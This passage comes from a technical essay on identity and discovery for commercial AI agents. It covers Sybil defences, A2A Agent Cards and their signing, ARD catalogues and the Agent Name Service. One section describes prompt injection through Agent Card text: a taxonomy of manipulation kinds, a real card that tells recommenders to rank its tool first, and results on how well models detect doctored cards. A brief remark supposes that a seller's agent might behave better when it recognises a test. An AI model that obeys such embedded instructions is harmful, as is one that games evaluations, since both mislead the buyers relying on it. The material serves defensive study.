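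SybilGuard sends a long route through the network from each participant. Each participant pairs its links at random and keeps the pairing, so a route arriving from one friend always leaves towards the same other friend. Two routes that use the same link in the same direction therefore stay together from then on. Harbour accepts a stranger if enough of Harbour's routes cross the stranger's.

Most of Harbour's routes stay among honest participants. A fake's route can meet them only by crossing an attack edge, and all routes that cross the same edge merge into one. These routes differ only in how many steps they have left, so a route length of 2,000 steps allows at most about 2,000 fakes per attack edge.

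A second protocol reduced this number greatly. Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, in *SybilLimit*, compared the two on an artificial network with a million honest members:

| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes accepted per attack edge | About 2,000 | About 10 |
| How this grows with *n* honest members | √*n* · log *n* | log *n* |
| Attack edges at which the limit fails | About 15,000 | About 100,000 |
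| Attack edges needed for fakes to outnumber honest members | About 500 | Nearly 100,000 |

Both protocols assume that honest people form a fast-mixing network, in which a random walk soon reaches a point nearly independent of where it started. A large group of fakes connected through only a few attack edges makes the network mix slowly, because walks rarely enter or leave the group. Yu and colleagues tested the assumption on data from Friendster, LiveJournal (the source of most early FOAF files) and DBLP (a database of computer science publications), and found that walks of 10 to 20 steps were enough.

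### Real friends come in clusters

Later studies were less encouraging. *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) compared SybilGuard and SybilLimit with two similar schemes on an artificial network of two honest communities. Each community had 256 members, with only a few links between the two, and one member served as the trusted starting point. All four schemes ranked that member's community first. Their rankings put the community's boundary in nearly the same place but ordered the members on either side of it differently.

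So the schemes were finding the starting member's community. Honest people outside it looked much like fakes, because they too had few links to it. An attacker could exploit this by placing a few links close to the starting member. If Harbour's partners were all British hotels, a reputable travel company in Korea might score no better than a fake one.

In *SoK*, Alvisi, Clement and colleagues surveyed the field and concluded that its assumptions "do not appear to hold in actual social networks". They also simulated an attack on data from 63,392 Facebook users in New Orleans. The attacker made a fake copy of the entire network and sent real users as many link requests as there were friendships among those users. The researchers measured conductance, which is low when a network has a narrow bottleneck.

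| Share of requests accepted | Attack edges | Estimated conductance |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0.020 |
| 1% | 8,119 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 81,434 | 0.020 |

The weaker attack produced an obvious bottleneck. When one user in ten accepted a link, the bottleneck disappeared and the network looked as it had before. How much protection links offer therefore depends on how readily people accept them. Attackers on RenRen, a Chinese social network, had also used crude methods that differed from the attacks these schemes were designed to stop. Alvisi and colleagues found that even the most advanced schemes could not defend against these methods without some simple additional checks.

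They recommend that each participant list only as many of the most trustworthy others as it needs, rather than try to classify everyone. It can make this list by running a version of PageRank in which every walk starts from itself. The amount of work then depends on the length of the list, not the size of the network. This suits Harbour, which doesn't need to judge every purchasing agent. It could offer free holds to the few hundred it trusts most and ask the rest to pay.

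### Counting operators instead of agents

Computing trust from links works even less well for AI agents than for people, because links between agents can be as easy to create as the identities themselves. Two agents can satisfy `foaf:knows` by exchanging messages, without the shared work that makes two people colleagues. An agent set up to be helpful might accept every link request, and an attacker would then get far more than one in ten accepted.

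The assumption that each honest party has one identity also fails. Northgate may run a thousand purchasing agents, all linked to one another and connected to the outside world through three partner hotels. SybilLimit would treat these agents as a thousand fakes behind three attack edges and, at ten per edge, accept only about thirty of them, even though none is dishonest.

Harbour's limit applies to customers, so it should count distinct operators. All of Northgate's agents could then share one allowance, and each link would run from one operator to another. A link could represent something costly, such as a year of paid invoices. Such a link would be much closer to the strong trust Yu and colleagues had in mind than a link between two agents is.

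Harbour could run Advogato's calculation on such a network, starting from itself, but the limit might still be too high. If five partner hotels with a capacity of 4 each vouched for dishonest operators, fifteen fake operators could get in, and at five rooms each they could hold 75 rooms. Harbour could lower the capacities but would then turn away more honest strangers.

Counting operators also leaves some hard cases. One person can own several companies, and two separate companies can secretly cooperate. Hotels owned by the same parent company may compete with each other and reasonably expect separate allowances. Links can't resolve these cases, although company ownership records might help.

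### What a new identity could cost

The relaunch of Digg, a site where users vote on links, suggests how badly voting can fare when accounts are free. Digg reopened in January 2026 and, according to Discourse's *The Digg lesson* (2026), promised trust signals and defences against AI-driven spam. It closed two months later. In a closing statement quoted in Messina's *Digg shuts down again*, the company said spammers arrived within hours because Google still gave weight to links from Digg. It banned tens of thousands of accounts and used both its own tools and outside vendors' products, but could no longer trust the votes. The company blamed "sophisticated AI agents and automated accounts" without separating the two, so it isn't clear how much of the damage AI agents did.

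Screening applicants by hand has become harder too. In a July 2025 post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Kyle Kingsbury (Aphyr) described account applications on Mastodon, a network of independently run social sites. Kingsbury strongly suspected that a marketing firm or its subcontractor was using a language model to write plausible applications and then post spam. A language model spares the applicant the effort of writing an application, but the host still has to read it and may reject a real person by mistake.

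Neither episode was a controlled test, and neither involved agents making purchases. They do show that attackers will create accounts in bulk when the accounts are free and worth something. Harbour could make each identity more expensive in several ways:

| Cost | How an attacker could get round it | Whom it would exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Computing puzzle | Rent faster computers | Operators with weak hardware |
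| Fee per identity | Pay it when the gain is larger | Operators with little money, and honest ones with many agents |
| Refundable deposit | Use the same money again after each refund | Operators without spare cash |
| Proof of personhood, a check that each identity belongs to a different human | Buy or borrow other people's proofs | People without accepted documents or unwilling to share personal data |
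| Vouching | Fool or pay an existing member | Newcomers with no contacts |

CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to tell people from programs, are a poor choice here. Alvisi and colleagues put the price of beating one at a fraction of a cent, and a test designed to stop programs would also stop honest agents. Limiting each internet address to one identity isn't much better. It penalises people who share an address, such as the staff of one office, and attackers can take over other people's addresses.

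**Fees** deter fake identities only when they exceed what an identity is worth to the attacker. Ruderman suggested starting PageRank's walks from the main page of each registered domain, because a domain cost about $10. If Harbour allowed five free rooms per domain, an attacker could get forty rooms by buying eight domains for $80. A competitor might pay that to keep the rooms off the market during a festival. A $500 fee would deter the competitor, but it would also deter a walking club that wants three rooms once a year.

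Proof of personhood and checks of official documents make large attacks much harder. Yu and colleagues noted that a central authority could easily control Sybil attacks by tying each identity to a government-issued number. They also warned that it might be impossible to find one authority that everyone trusts, and that requiring sensitive information or payment could scare many people away. Companies pose another problem because they aren't people. Northgate would need an employee to prove personhood on its behalf, and a company with a thousand employees could present a thousand proofs.

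Vouching is easy for honest operators once they have partners, but new operators start without any. In a set of slides, Golbeck calls people with no links "friendless" and people whose links don't reach the main network "outsiders", and notes that neither group benefits much from systems that rely on links.

For hotel rooms, the best solution may be to charge per room instead of per identity. If Harbour asks for a refundable $20 deposit per room, forty rooms tie up $800 whether one agent or eight request them. The attacker gains nothing by inventing names, so Harbour no longer has to count them. The deposit also avoids the weakness in Douceur's puzzles, because money held for a week can't secure other rooms during the same week. The walking club would need only $60, although it would have to trust Harbour to return the money.

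This doesn't work for votes and ratings, which depend on the number of separate parties. Suppose Harbour relies on other operators' ratings of Northgate, whether in profiles or on a public ledger such as ERC-8004. Requiring each reviewer to have paid Northgate wouldn't help much, since a dishonest Northgate could create the reviewers, have them pay it, and send the money back. Harbour would do better to count only ratings from operators that it or its partners have traded with, even if that leaves most strangers unrated.

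## A2A Agent Cards as self-published capability records

Even an agent that nobody has rated can describe itself in an Agent Card, a file that lists its skills, address and login requirements. Agent Cards are part of the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) and are written in JSON, a text format in which every value has a label. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, Google released A2A in April 2025 and transferred it to the Linux Foundation two months later. IBM merged a competing protocol into it that August, and more than 150 organisations now support A2A.

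### A card for Harbour's booking agent

Under A2A, the agent that receives requests publishes the card. Harbour Travel's agent sells hotel rooms, so its card might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "Harbour booking agent",
  "description": "Quotes, holds and books hotel rooms for groups.",
  "version": "3.1",
  "provider": {
    "organization": "Harbour Travel",
    "url": "https://harbour.example"
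  },
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    { "url": "https://harbour.example/a2a/rooms",
      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0" }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": false },
  "securitySchemes": {
    "cert": { "mtlsSecurityScheme":
              { "description": "Client certificate" } }
  },
  "defaultInputModes": ["application/json"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
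  "skills": [
    { "id": "group-hold",
      "name": "Hold rooms for a group",
      "description": "Holds up to 60 rooms for one week.",
      "tags": ["hotel", "group", "hold"] }
  ]
}
```

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines fourteen fields for a card and requires eight of them. The `provider` field, which names the organisation behind the agent, is optional, so a card can be valid without indicating who is responsible for the agent.

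`supportedInterfaces` lists the addresses where the agent takes requests, with the message format and A2A version for each. `capabilities` covers technical features, such as whether the agent can send partial results while it works. `skills` lists what the agent can do, which most people would call its capabilities. Each skill needs an ID, a name, a description and some tags, and the publisher can add sample requests.

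`securitySchemes` lists the ways a client can log in. Harbour's card lists mutual TLS, in which the client presents a certificate, as it does in WebID-TLS. In WebID-TLS the server then looks for the certificate's key in the client's profile, but A2A doesn't include this step. Clients have to get their credentials outside the protocol, so a client Harbour doesn't know may have to sign up first.

### From the card to a booking

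Suppose Northgate's purchasing agent wants forty rooms and has heard of Harbour. It would go through these steps:

1. It fetches `https://harbour.example/.well-known/agent-card.json`. Every A2A agent with its own domain can put its card at this path. The purchasing agent could also get the card from a registry or from its own settings.
2. It reads the description and skills, and its language model decides whether Harbour's agent suits the job.
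3. It goes down the list of interfaces and picks the first one it can use.
4. It gets whatever credentials the card asks for.
5. It sends a message to the interface's address, with the A2A version and the credentials attached.
6. Harbour's agent either replies directly or opens a task with an ID. Northgate's agent can use the ID to check whether the task is still in progress, needs more information, or has finished, failed or been rejected.

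Harbour can also offer a longer card to clients that have logged in. It might put its group rates there to hide them from competitors.

The purchasing agent doesn't need a card for this, because it only sends requests. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an A2A request carries the message and the credentials required by the receiving agent's login scheme. Northgate can therefore learn a good deal about Harbour from its card, but Harbour learns about Northgate only from the message and the login. Harbour could answer its questions about the unknown buyer from a card only if Northgate published one and Harbour knew where to find it.

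### What the card has that FOAF lacked, and the reverse

| | Northgate's FOAF profile | Harbour's Agent Card |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A URI that any other file can refer to | No identifier field, only a readable name |
| Operator | A property borrowed from PROV-O | The optional `provider` field |
| Skills | No suitable property | A list with written descriptions |
| Where to send requests | A property borrowed from schema.org | `supportedInterfaces` |
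| Links to other agents | `seeAlso`, `maker` and, for people, `knows` | None |

An Agent Card is much better than a FOAF profile for interacting with an agent. Any A2A client can interpret the card's `supportedInterfaces` field, whereas the publisher of a FOAF profile had to borrow a term from another vocabulary and hope that readers knew it.

A2A has no shared vocabulary for the skills themselves. Harbour made up the ID `group-hold`, and another hotel might call the same service `block-booking`. FOAF's designers needed common terms because the software of their day couldn't interpret ordinary prose. A language model can match the two services from the hotels' descriptions.

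A crawler could get from Tom Webb's FOAF file to Ana's, but Harbour's card has no standard field for the address of another agent's card. Its addresses lead to Harbour's own service and website. Publishers could add links through A2A's extension mechanism, but a crawler would have to know the extension to follow them. Without links, someone looking for cards has to guess addresses or use a catalogue, and Advogato's metric and SybilLimit would have no network to run on.

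Agent Cards avoid FOAF's false merges because A2A has no rule for merging cards that share a value. A card's identity comes from the address where the client found it. Since the path in that address is fixed, a company with separate booking and refunds agents has to give each one its own subdomain or distribute the cards some other way.

### Signing a card

*Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, describes how someone could tamper with a card to direct Northgate's requests to another server, remove a login requirement or add skills that the agent doesn't have. A signature lets Northgate detect these changes.

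Two copies of a card can contain the same information but differ in spacing or the order of the fields, which would break an ordinary signature. Harbour's software therefore puts the card into a standard form before signing it:

1. It leaves out the `signatures` field and certain fields that contain only default values.
2. It sorts the remaining fields by name and removes unnecessary spaces.
3. It writes a header with the signing algorithm and the key's ID. The header can also contain `jku`, a web address for the public key.
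4. It encodes the header and the card, joins them with a full stop, and signs the result with the private key.
5. It adds the header and the signature to the card.

In short:

```
signed text = BASE64URL(header) + "." + BASE64URL(card in standard form)
```

Northgate's software repeats the first two steps on the card it received, gets the public key and checks the signature.

The signature protects Northgate only if the key comes from a source it can trust. An attacker who replaces the card can sign the new one with their own key and point `jku` to it, and the signature will be valid. Northgate should therefore accept only keys from Harbour's domain or keys it already has on file. An attacker who has taken over Harbour's web server can still replace both the card and the public key, but Northgate could detect the switch if it had saved the key from an earlier visit, as with WebID. A card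 can have several signatures, so when Harbour changes its own key, it can sign with both the old key and the new one for a while.

An attacker could also delete the signature. The A2A specification makes signing optional and recommends that clients verify at least one signature before trusting a card. AG2's software leaves both signing and checking off by default. *Law at the Speed of AI* calls the assurance "a baseline rather than a guarantee" because it applies only where agents choose to sign.

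### How many cards there are

For *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, Lane (2026) searched for Agent Cards in July using APIs.io, Kin Lane's catalogue of companies that offer APIs, the interfaces through which programs use a service. These companies ought to be among the first to publish cards. Of the 22,341 web hosts in the catalogue, 20,185 answered, and 65 providers had a card, or about 0.3%.

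Lane judged that only 10 of the 65 cards passed every check against A2A 1.0 and that 41 had serious faults. Those grades are doubtful because some of the checks seem to come from an older version. For example, Lane counted `supportedInterfaces` as an error, although version 1.0 requires it. Lane also marked down 40 cards for lacking `protocolVersion`. In 1.0 this field belongs inside each interface entry, as in Harbour's card, so some of those cards may have been correct if Lane looked for it only at the top level. The notes in *a2a-protocol-types 0.5.0*, a code library for A2A, list both fields among the changes in 1.0.

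Other problems counted as faults under either version. Twelve cards had something other than a list under `skills`, and one had no name. Fifteen providers still used `agent.json`, a path that A2A abandoned in July 2025 and that current clients don't check. Lane blamed a lack of tools to alert publishers to their mistakes. APIs.io had trouble with its own card too. In October it published *The A2A CLI turns any script into an agent* (2026), whose full title adds that A2A's command-line tool "refused our own card".

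The numbers have risen since. An undated version of the catalogue, *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, lists 421 providers and grades 258 of them as conformant. By mid-November, Lane's *X Has A Docs Platform Agent Card. What Reddit And Meta Publish* (2026) referred to 934 conformant cards. It isn't clear how much of this growth came from new cards rather than a bigger catalogue or different checks. *One Missing Field Keeps 53 Agent Cards Out of the Registry* (2026), which APIs.io published in September, suggests that small formatting rules can change the totals a lot.

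A wider search found fewer cards. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) tried 36.1 million registered domains from a March 2026 web crawl and found 310 valid cards, about one per 116,000 domains. This is probably an undercount, because they probed registered domains and so may have missed cards on subdomains, and because they discarded any file without all eight fields that 1.0 requires. Neither they nor Lane reported what share of the cards had signatures.

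Many of the cards in Lane's catalogue describe little. In *OpenSea Ships An A2A Card That Points At Real Work*, Lane (2026) found that most of the companies in a series of comparisons had a card with one generic skill, served by the platform that hosts their documentation. As with LiveJournal's FOAF export, one platform produces files for customers who may not know they have them. This finding weakens Lane's July argument that a card is nearly impossible to fake because it has to come from the provider's own host. A card may come from that host even if nobody at the company decided to offer an agent.

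Some publishers use the card without the A2A protocol. Lane noticed that the cards of Pydantic, a software company, and Phish.in, an archive of live recordings by the band Phish, led to servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI models to tools. Lane took this to mean that companies want a standard place to describe what they offer to agents, whichever protocol the agents use. That seems right, and it is more encouraging for self-published profiles than the raw counts. But none of these figures measure how often an agent fetched a card and acted on it.

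### Advertisements that a language model reads

Suppose Northgate's agent has found three hotel agents and has no information about them beyond their cards. Its language model reads the descriptions and picks one. The choice therefore depends on the sellers' own advertising, which usually no person will read first. According to Google Cloud's *JSON schemas*, Google's agent registry uses the text in the skills field for keyword search, so a seller's wording can also affect which agents make the shortlist.

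A language model receives an Agent Card's text in the same stream as its own instructions, so a sentence in a description can work as a command. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sorted such manipulations into ten kinds. Some give the model direct instructions, and others sway it with unsupported boasts or performance figures. A card can also list skills that the agent doesn't have, or skills that look harmless individually but are dangerous in combination. Several of the ten hide the manipulation from a checker, for example by burying it in pages of innocent text.

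Two annotators read all 310 cards from the web search. They labelled 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card, from emc2ai.io, promoted a tool for cryptocurrency analysis. Its marketing copy included a sentence, next to an accuracy figure of 94.7%, suggesting that whoever recommends such tools put this one first. The sentence looked much like ordinary promotion. The annotators judged only the text, so the sellers behind the 282 benign cards may or may not be able to do what they advertise.

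There is less evidence on how much a false description changes an agent's choice. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues cite a controlled experiment by Deshmukh, Rajurkar and Mamidwar (2026) in which altered cards redirected agents to an attacker's server. Their own experiments tested whether language models notice a doctored card when told to look for one. They took 60 benign cards from the web and made ten altered versions of each, one for each kind of manipulation. Nine models then judged all 660 cards. The table shows five of the models.

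| Model | Unsupported boasts caught | All manipulations caught | Original cards wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 97.0% | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75% | 91.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 52% | 86.3% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60% | 68.8% | 0.0% |
| Phi-4 | 17% | 56.8% | 26.7% |

All five models spotted direct instructions at least as well as their overall figures suggest, and even Phi-4 caught 67%. Boasts were harder for most, presumably because honest sellers boast too. A model that misses an unsupported boast when looking for one seems unlikely to discount it when choosing a hotel, although the experiment didn't test that. Small, cheap models are also the ones a company might use for routine purchasing.

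The models did worse on the real cards. GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 that the annotators distrusted, but it also flagged 14 benign ones, so more than a third of its warnings were wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 and wrongly flagged about 129 others. A hotel whose card gets a false warning loses the booking and may never find out why. The task is difficult partly because nobody has a clear line between sales talk and manipulation. The two annotators disagreed about ten cards, and each time one chose "benign" and the other "suspicious".

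### Checking a seller's claims

Northgate could start by keeping the card's text away from the model that makes the purchase. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues check cards with a separate model that has no tools or memory, so a card that manipulates the checker can't make it buy anything. They also use fixed rules, which the card's text can't manipulate, to catch disguised characters and suspicious web addresses. The check takes about one to seventeen seconds per card, depending on the model.

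This helps against manipulative text but does little against lies. Suppose the Quickrooms bot has no rooms to sell but publishes a card with the same description as Harbour's. A checker would have no reason to object, because the wording is modest and the skill fits the business.

Another option is for someone other than the publisher to write the description. In *Cartograph* (2026), a design for helping agents find tools, a separate operator writes and signs the text that agents search. The operator can use the publisher's description as a hint but never copies it word for word. This should remove most hidden instructions and much of the boasting. But if the operator knows only what Quickrooms has written about itself, the new description will repeat the false claim in more sober language. Northgate also has to trust the operator.

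**Test tasks** give better evidence of what an agent can do. Northgate could ask each hotel agent for a price it already knows, or request a hold on one room and telephone the hotel to confirm it. Quickrooms would fail the second test immediately. It is easy to test a quotation but hard to test anything important, because the only real proof that an agent can deliver forty rooms on a busy weekend is to have it do so. A seller may also recognise a test and behave better than usual, and a pass may mean little once the seller changes the model behind its agent.

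A record of past work covers more than a test does. A2A tracks the state of every task, so Northgate could count how many of Harbour's tasks finished and how many failed. But the seller's agent reports those states. Quickrooms can mark a booking as completed without making it, so Northgate has to record whether the guests got their rooms. A new hotel has no record, and ratings from other buyers bring back the problem of fake reviewers. Signed statements from someone who has examined the agent might help a new hotel, if Northgate trusts the examiner.

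Northgate could combine these by using cards to draw up a list, booking two rooms with a new seller, and ordering more if the booking goes well. A patient fraudster would honour the first booking, then take the money for forty rooms without providing them, so Northgate's payment terms probably protect it better than any check on the card. If it pays only after the guests check in, a false description can still leave forty people without beds, but Quickrooms earns nothing from it.

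## Agent profiles tied to domain names

Northgate's purchasing agent must find hotels' Agent Cards before it can compare them, and a card has no field that leads to other cards. Two designs from 2026 use domain names to help. Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) lets an agent search descriptions that companies publish on their own domains. The Agent Name Service (ANS) gives an agent a certificate for a name based on a domain, so strangers can check whom they are dealing with.

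### A catalogue on Harbour's website

ARD is the closer of the two to FOAF. A company lists its agents and tools in a file on its own website, and anyone may crawl the file and build an index from it. Bu, Guha and Smith (2026) published the current version, 0.91, as a proposal in August, titled *ARD Specification*. This version makes every entry a node in JSON-LD, a form of RDF written in JSON.

Harbour Travel could put this file at `https://harbour.example/.well-known/ai-catalog.json`:

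```
{
  "specVersion": "1.0",
  "host": { "displayName": "Harbour Travel" },
  "entries": [
    { "identifier": "urn:air:harbour.example:rooms:booking-agent",
      "displayName": "Harbour booking agent",
      "type": "application/a2a-agent-card+json",
      "url": "https://harbour.example/.well-known/agent-card.json",
      "description": "Quotes, holds and books rooms for groups.",
      "representativeQueries": [
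        "hold forty hotel rooms for a week",
        "get a group rate for a conference" ] }
  ]
}
```

The identifier is a name that contains Harbour's domain and stays the same if Harbour moves the agent to another server and changes the `url`. The type shows that the `url` leads to an Agent Card. Other entries can describe an MCP server, another catalogue or a whole index, so a crawler can get from one catalogue to the next. Indexes compare the sample queries with what searchers ask for.

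JSON-LD lets a publisher take terms from several vocabularies. Harbour's file uses only ARD's default terms, but Harbour could add schema.org's `areaServed` to list the towns where it has rooms. Indexes that recognise the term can use it, and those that don't are meant to preserve it. FOAF's founders also planned for publishers to mix vocabularies. R.V. Guha, one of ARD's authors, edited the RDF Schema standard with FOAF's co-founder Dan Brickley and later created schema.org.

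Harbour can also advertise the catalogue on its homepage, in a DNS record or in `robots.txt`, the file that gives crawlers instructions. The fixed path should make this unnecessary, but other standards have fixed paths too. *What Your Agentic Front Door Should Look Like In .well-known* (Lane, 2026) counts 119 of them.

### Who may use Harbour's name

Nothing stops the Quickrooms bot's owner from publishing an entry with Harbour's identifier and a Quickrooms address. An index therefore has to check who is behind an entry. An earlier draft from May, Bu, Courtney and colleagues' *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification* (2026), explains how:

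1. The index takes the domain, `harbour.example`, out of the identifier.
2. It compares this domain with the one in the entry's trust manifest, a block that gives a cryptographic identity for the agent.
3. It asks for proof of that identity, such as a certificate issued by `harbour.example`.
4. If the domains differ or the proof fails, it rejects the entry.

If Harbour's file had a trust manifest, Quickrooms could copy it but couldn't produce the proof. But the manifest is optional, and Harbour's file doesn't have one. An index could fall back on the rule that protected Northgate's FOAF record, and accept an entry named after `harbour.example` only from a file on that domain.

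That rule would reject one of the May draft's own examples. In it, a developer called Alice has a weather agent on the AI platform Hugging Face, so the agent's identifier contains Hugging Face's domain, `hf.co`. But Alice's catalogue is on GitHub's web hosting, and Alice has no trust manifest, so an index cannot distinguish this honest entry from a false claim to an `hf.co` name.

specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* points out that a trust manifest's signature covers the manifest but not the entries. Someone who broke into Harbour's server could change the booking agent's `url` to a Quickrooms address, and the signature would still be valid. As with a signed Agent Card, the intruder could also replace a public key kept on the same server. For these reasons, specification.website's owners removed the signature from their own catalogue. They recommend signing only when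 the key is somewhere an intruder on the web server can't reach.

All of this helps a buyer identify a seller. ARD leaves logins to A2A and other protocols, so a purchasing agent's catalogue entry doesn't prove to Harbour that a message came from that agent.

### How a search passes from one index to another

ARD's documents call its search services "registries", though they are really indexes. Northgate's agent might send its company's index this request:

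```
{
  "query": {
    "text": "hold forty hotel rooms for a week",
    "filter": { "type": ["application/a2a-agent-card+json"] }
  },
  "federation": "referrals"
}
```

If Northgate's index covers only its own expense and payroll agents, a search in `referrals` mode returns any matches it has, plus the addresses of other indexes, perhaps including one for travel. Northgate's agent chooses which of these to query and gets Harbour's entry from the travel index. In `auto` mode, Northgate's index would query the other indexes itself and merge the results. In `none` mode, it would search only its own list.

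Each result has a relevance score from 0 to 100. Bu and colleagues forbid software from treating the score as a measure of trust or safety. A Quickrooms entry with well-chosen sample queries could score 97 even if Quickrooms had no rooms to sell.

For API Evangelist's *ARD* (2026), Kin Lane looked for catalogues on 37,751 reachable domains in July and found nine publishers, or about one in 4,200. Only four of the nine passed ARD's official test. Two of the five that failed used `urn:ai:`, the prefix ARD had specified before changing it to `urn:air:`. Hardly anyone has used referrals between competing indexes so far. Lane queried four indexes, and every referral led to another index run by the same operator. The address for the "Public Agent Finder" in the specification's examples didn't work.

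These numbers warrant some caution because the full write-up of the survey, API Evangelist's *The ARD Standard* (2026), was "generated using artificial intelligence". But the official test tool produced the pass and fail verdicts, and the catalogues are public, so others can repeat the check.

Mohanadasan published a catalogue within two days of ARD's launch in June, and Hugging Face's client read it correctly (*I Shipped Agentic Resource Discovery on This Site*, 2026). But Cloudflare, which filtered the site's traffic, blocked ARD's own test tool because it identified itself as a generic Python program. Cloudflare let named AI crawlers through, including those of large AI companies, but it could also have blocked a small new index that used the same Python library as the test tool.

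### Whether a few indexes would decide who gets found

ARD's backers expect indexes to have this power. Microsoft writes in *Introducing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification*, "Whoever runs the discovery service controls the answer set." It presents this as an advantage for businesses, which can limit their employees' agents to approved services. If Northgate's index leaves out Harbour, that is much like a company choosing its suppliers today.

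The problem is more serious for the public, since most people would probably use whichever index came with their agent. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, already offers an ARD search service for its Copilot assistant. The service searches GitHub's curated catalogue unless the customer supplies a private one. In *Helping agents discover my site search with Agentic Resource Discovery*, Dries Buytaert, who created the website software Drupal, gives another example. An agent asked what people have written about Drupal's future will probably search Google, and may not check Buytaert's site or Drupal's.

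Google can also influence what people publish. *Google Lighthouse Adds Audit For AI Agent Resource Discovery* (Southern, 2026) reported that Google's tool for checking websites now includes an ARD test, which was due to appear in Chrome's developer tools. The test could lead site owners to publish far more than nine catalogues. But they might add them to pass the test, as blogging sites once exported FOAF files for members who had never asked for one. In that case, the number of files would again be weak evidence of how many agents read them.

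Starting an index takes little work. Mohanadasan wrote one in a few hundred lines of Python, and it could also search Hugging Face's index. Harbour keeps its domain and catalogue even if an index drops it.

Anyone may start an index, but a few indexes will probably determine which unfamiliar sellers most buyers see. Anyone may crawl the web too, and a few search engines still get most of the searches. The *ARD Specification* also suggests ranking results partly by usage patterns, which would favour indexes that already have many users. Referrals between indexes could reduce this concentration, but an index's operator has little commercial reason to send users to a competitor.

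The companies that wrote the standard would be among the competitors. API Evangelist's *Agentic Resource Discovery* describes version 0.9 as having no foundation or charter, with three authors controlling changes to the text. Lane also has an interest, since API Evangelist is building a register of which catalogues conform and a tool that writes catalogues.

### Registering Northgate's agent

Harbour still needs to know who is asking for forty rooms, and ANS was designed to establish that. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, announced ANS on 23 June 2026. Riley (2026), in *Linux Foundation extends DNS to AI agents with new Agent Name Service*, traces it to a research paper led by Ken Huang and co-authored by Vineeth Sai Narajala.

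The specifications are still drafts. The fullest account of the design is *Agent Name Service*, an architecture document from GoDaddy, a company that sells domain names. It predates the Linux Foundation's announcement, so some details may have changed. Under that design, Northgate would register its purchasing agent like this:

1. Northgate chooses the hostname `buyer.northgate.example` and generates a key pair. It sends a registration authority the hostname, a version number, an address where the agent takes messages, and a request for a certificate.
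2. The registration authority gives Northgate a challenge to complete in its DNS records or on its web server. Completing it proves that Northgate controls the hostname.
3. The authority issues an identity certificate for the name `ans://v2.3.0.buyer.northgate.example`. A separate, ordinary server certificate covers the hostname without the version.
4. The authority tells Northgate which DNS records to publish so that others can find and check the registration.
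5. The authority signs a record of the registration and sends it to a public log.

The log is append-only, meaning its operator can add entries but can't change old ones without leaving evidence. A Merkle tree makes such changes detectable. Software hashes every entry, hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats this until one value, the root, is left. Any change to an old entry changes the root. To prove that Northgate's registration is in the log, the operator supplies the hashes needed to recalculate the root from that entry. This takes about log₂ *n* hashes for *n* entries, or about 20 for a million entries.

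If Northgate changes the agent's software, it has to register a new version and get a new identity certificate. The hostname stays the same, and the log keeps both registrations.

### Checking the agent at Harbour

When the purchasing agent asks for the rooms, Harbour's software can check it in four steps:

1. The agent presents its identity certificate and proves that it has the matching private key.
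2. Harbour's software checks that a certificate authority it recognises signed the certificate.
3. It checks in the log that the registration exists and is still current. It can also compare the certificate with Northgate's DNS records.
4. Harbour's own rules decide whether this agent gets a free hold.

ANS leaves the last step to applications, which "still decide what a peer may do," according to the project's site, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*.

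A WebID login would also have shown that the sender held a key connected to Northgate's domain. ANS adds a dated history of versions, which could help Harbour work out what Northgate had registered on the day a booking went wrong. But Harbour has to trust a registration authority, which WebID didn't require.

The *Agent Name Service* document makes a weaker claim than Riley, who reported that ANS can show whether an agent's code has been altered. Northgate chooses the version number, and nothing cryptographic ties that number to the code that is running. An honest operator will register a new version when it changes its model, but a dishonest one can swap the model and keep the old certificate, and the log won't show the change. All copies of version 2.3.0 also have the same name, so Harbour can't use the name to single out a faulty copy.

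### Which parts of ANS are central

| Part | Who runs it | What Harbour relies on it for |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name system | Many organisations under one shared root | Giving each domain one holder at a time |
| Registration authority | Any organisation, and several can coexist | Checking control of the domain |
| Private certificate authority | One that the registration authority uses | Signing identity certificates |
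| Log | Any organisation, including the registration authority | Preserving the history |
| Search and rating services | Any organisation | Finding or rating agents, if Harbour wants this |

The domain name system is the only part that everyone has to share. But Harbour needs to install the root certificate of each private certificate authority it accepts. If Northgate registers with an authority that Harbour doesn't recognise, it can't use its certificate there. Agents would have good reason to choose the authorities that most businesses already accept, so a few authorities could become as important as ARD's largest indexes. They would also have more power than those indexes, because they could refuse an agent its certificate as well as leave it out of a search.

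One organisation may run both the registration authority and the log. An attacker who took over both could forge registrations. The design's main safeguard is to publish the log's root regularly on a separate shared ledger, so anyone comparing the two would notice if the operator had altered past entries. Separate operators would also help, since a forger would then need both to cooperate.

Other groups have proposed using the domain name system (DNS) without a registration authority. DNS-AID, a draft from the network company Infoblox, lets a client find an agent's address with one DNS query. Another draft, AID, puts the address in a DNS text record and has the agent sign messages to prove its identity. Both are individual submissions to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. AgentDNS, despite its name, would set up a separate naming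 system with central logins and billing instead of using DNS records.

### What a domain is worth as evidence

A domain costs money, though probably not enough to deter someone who wants forty free rooms. Buying one also leaves a partial trail, because the buyer normally gives contact and payment details to a registrar, the company that sells the name. Harbour may not be able to see these details, and some will be false, but a court can demand them.

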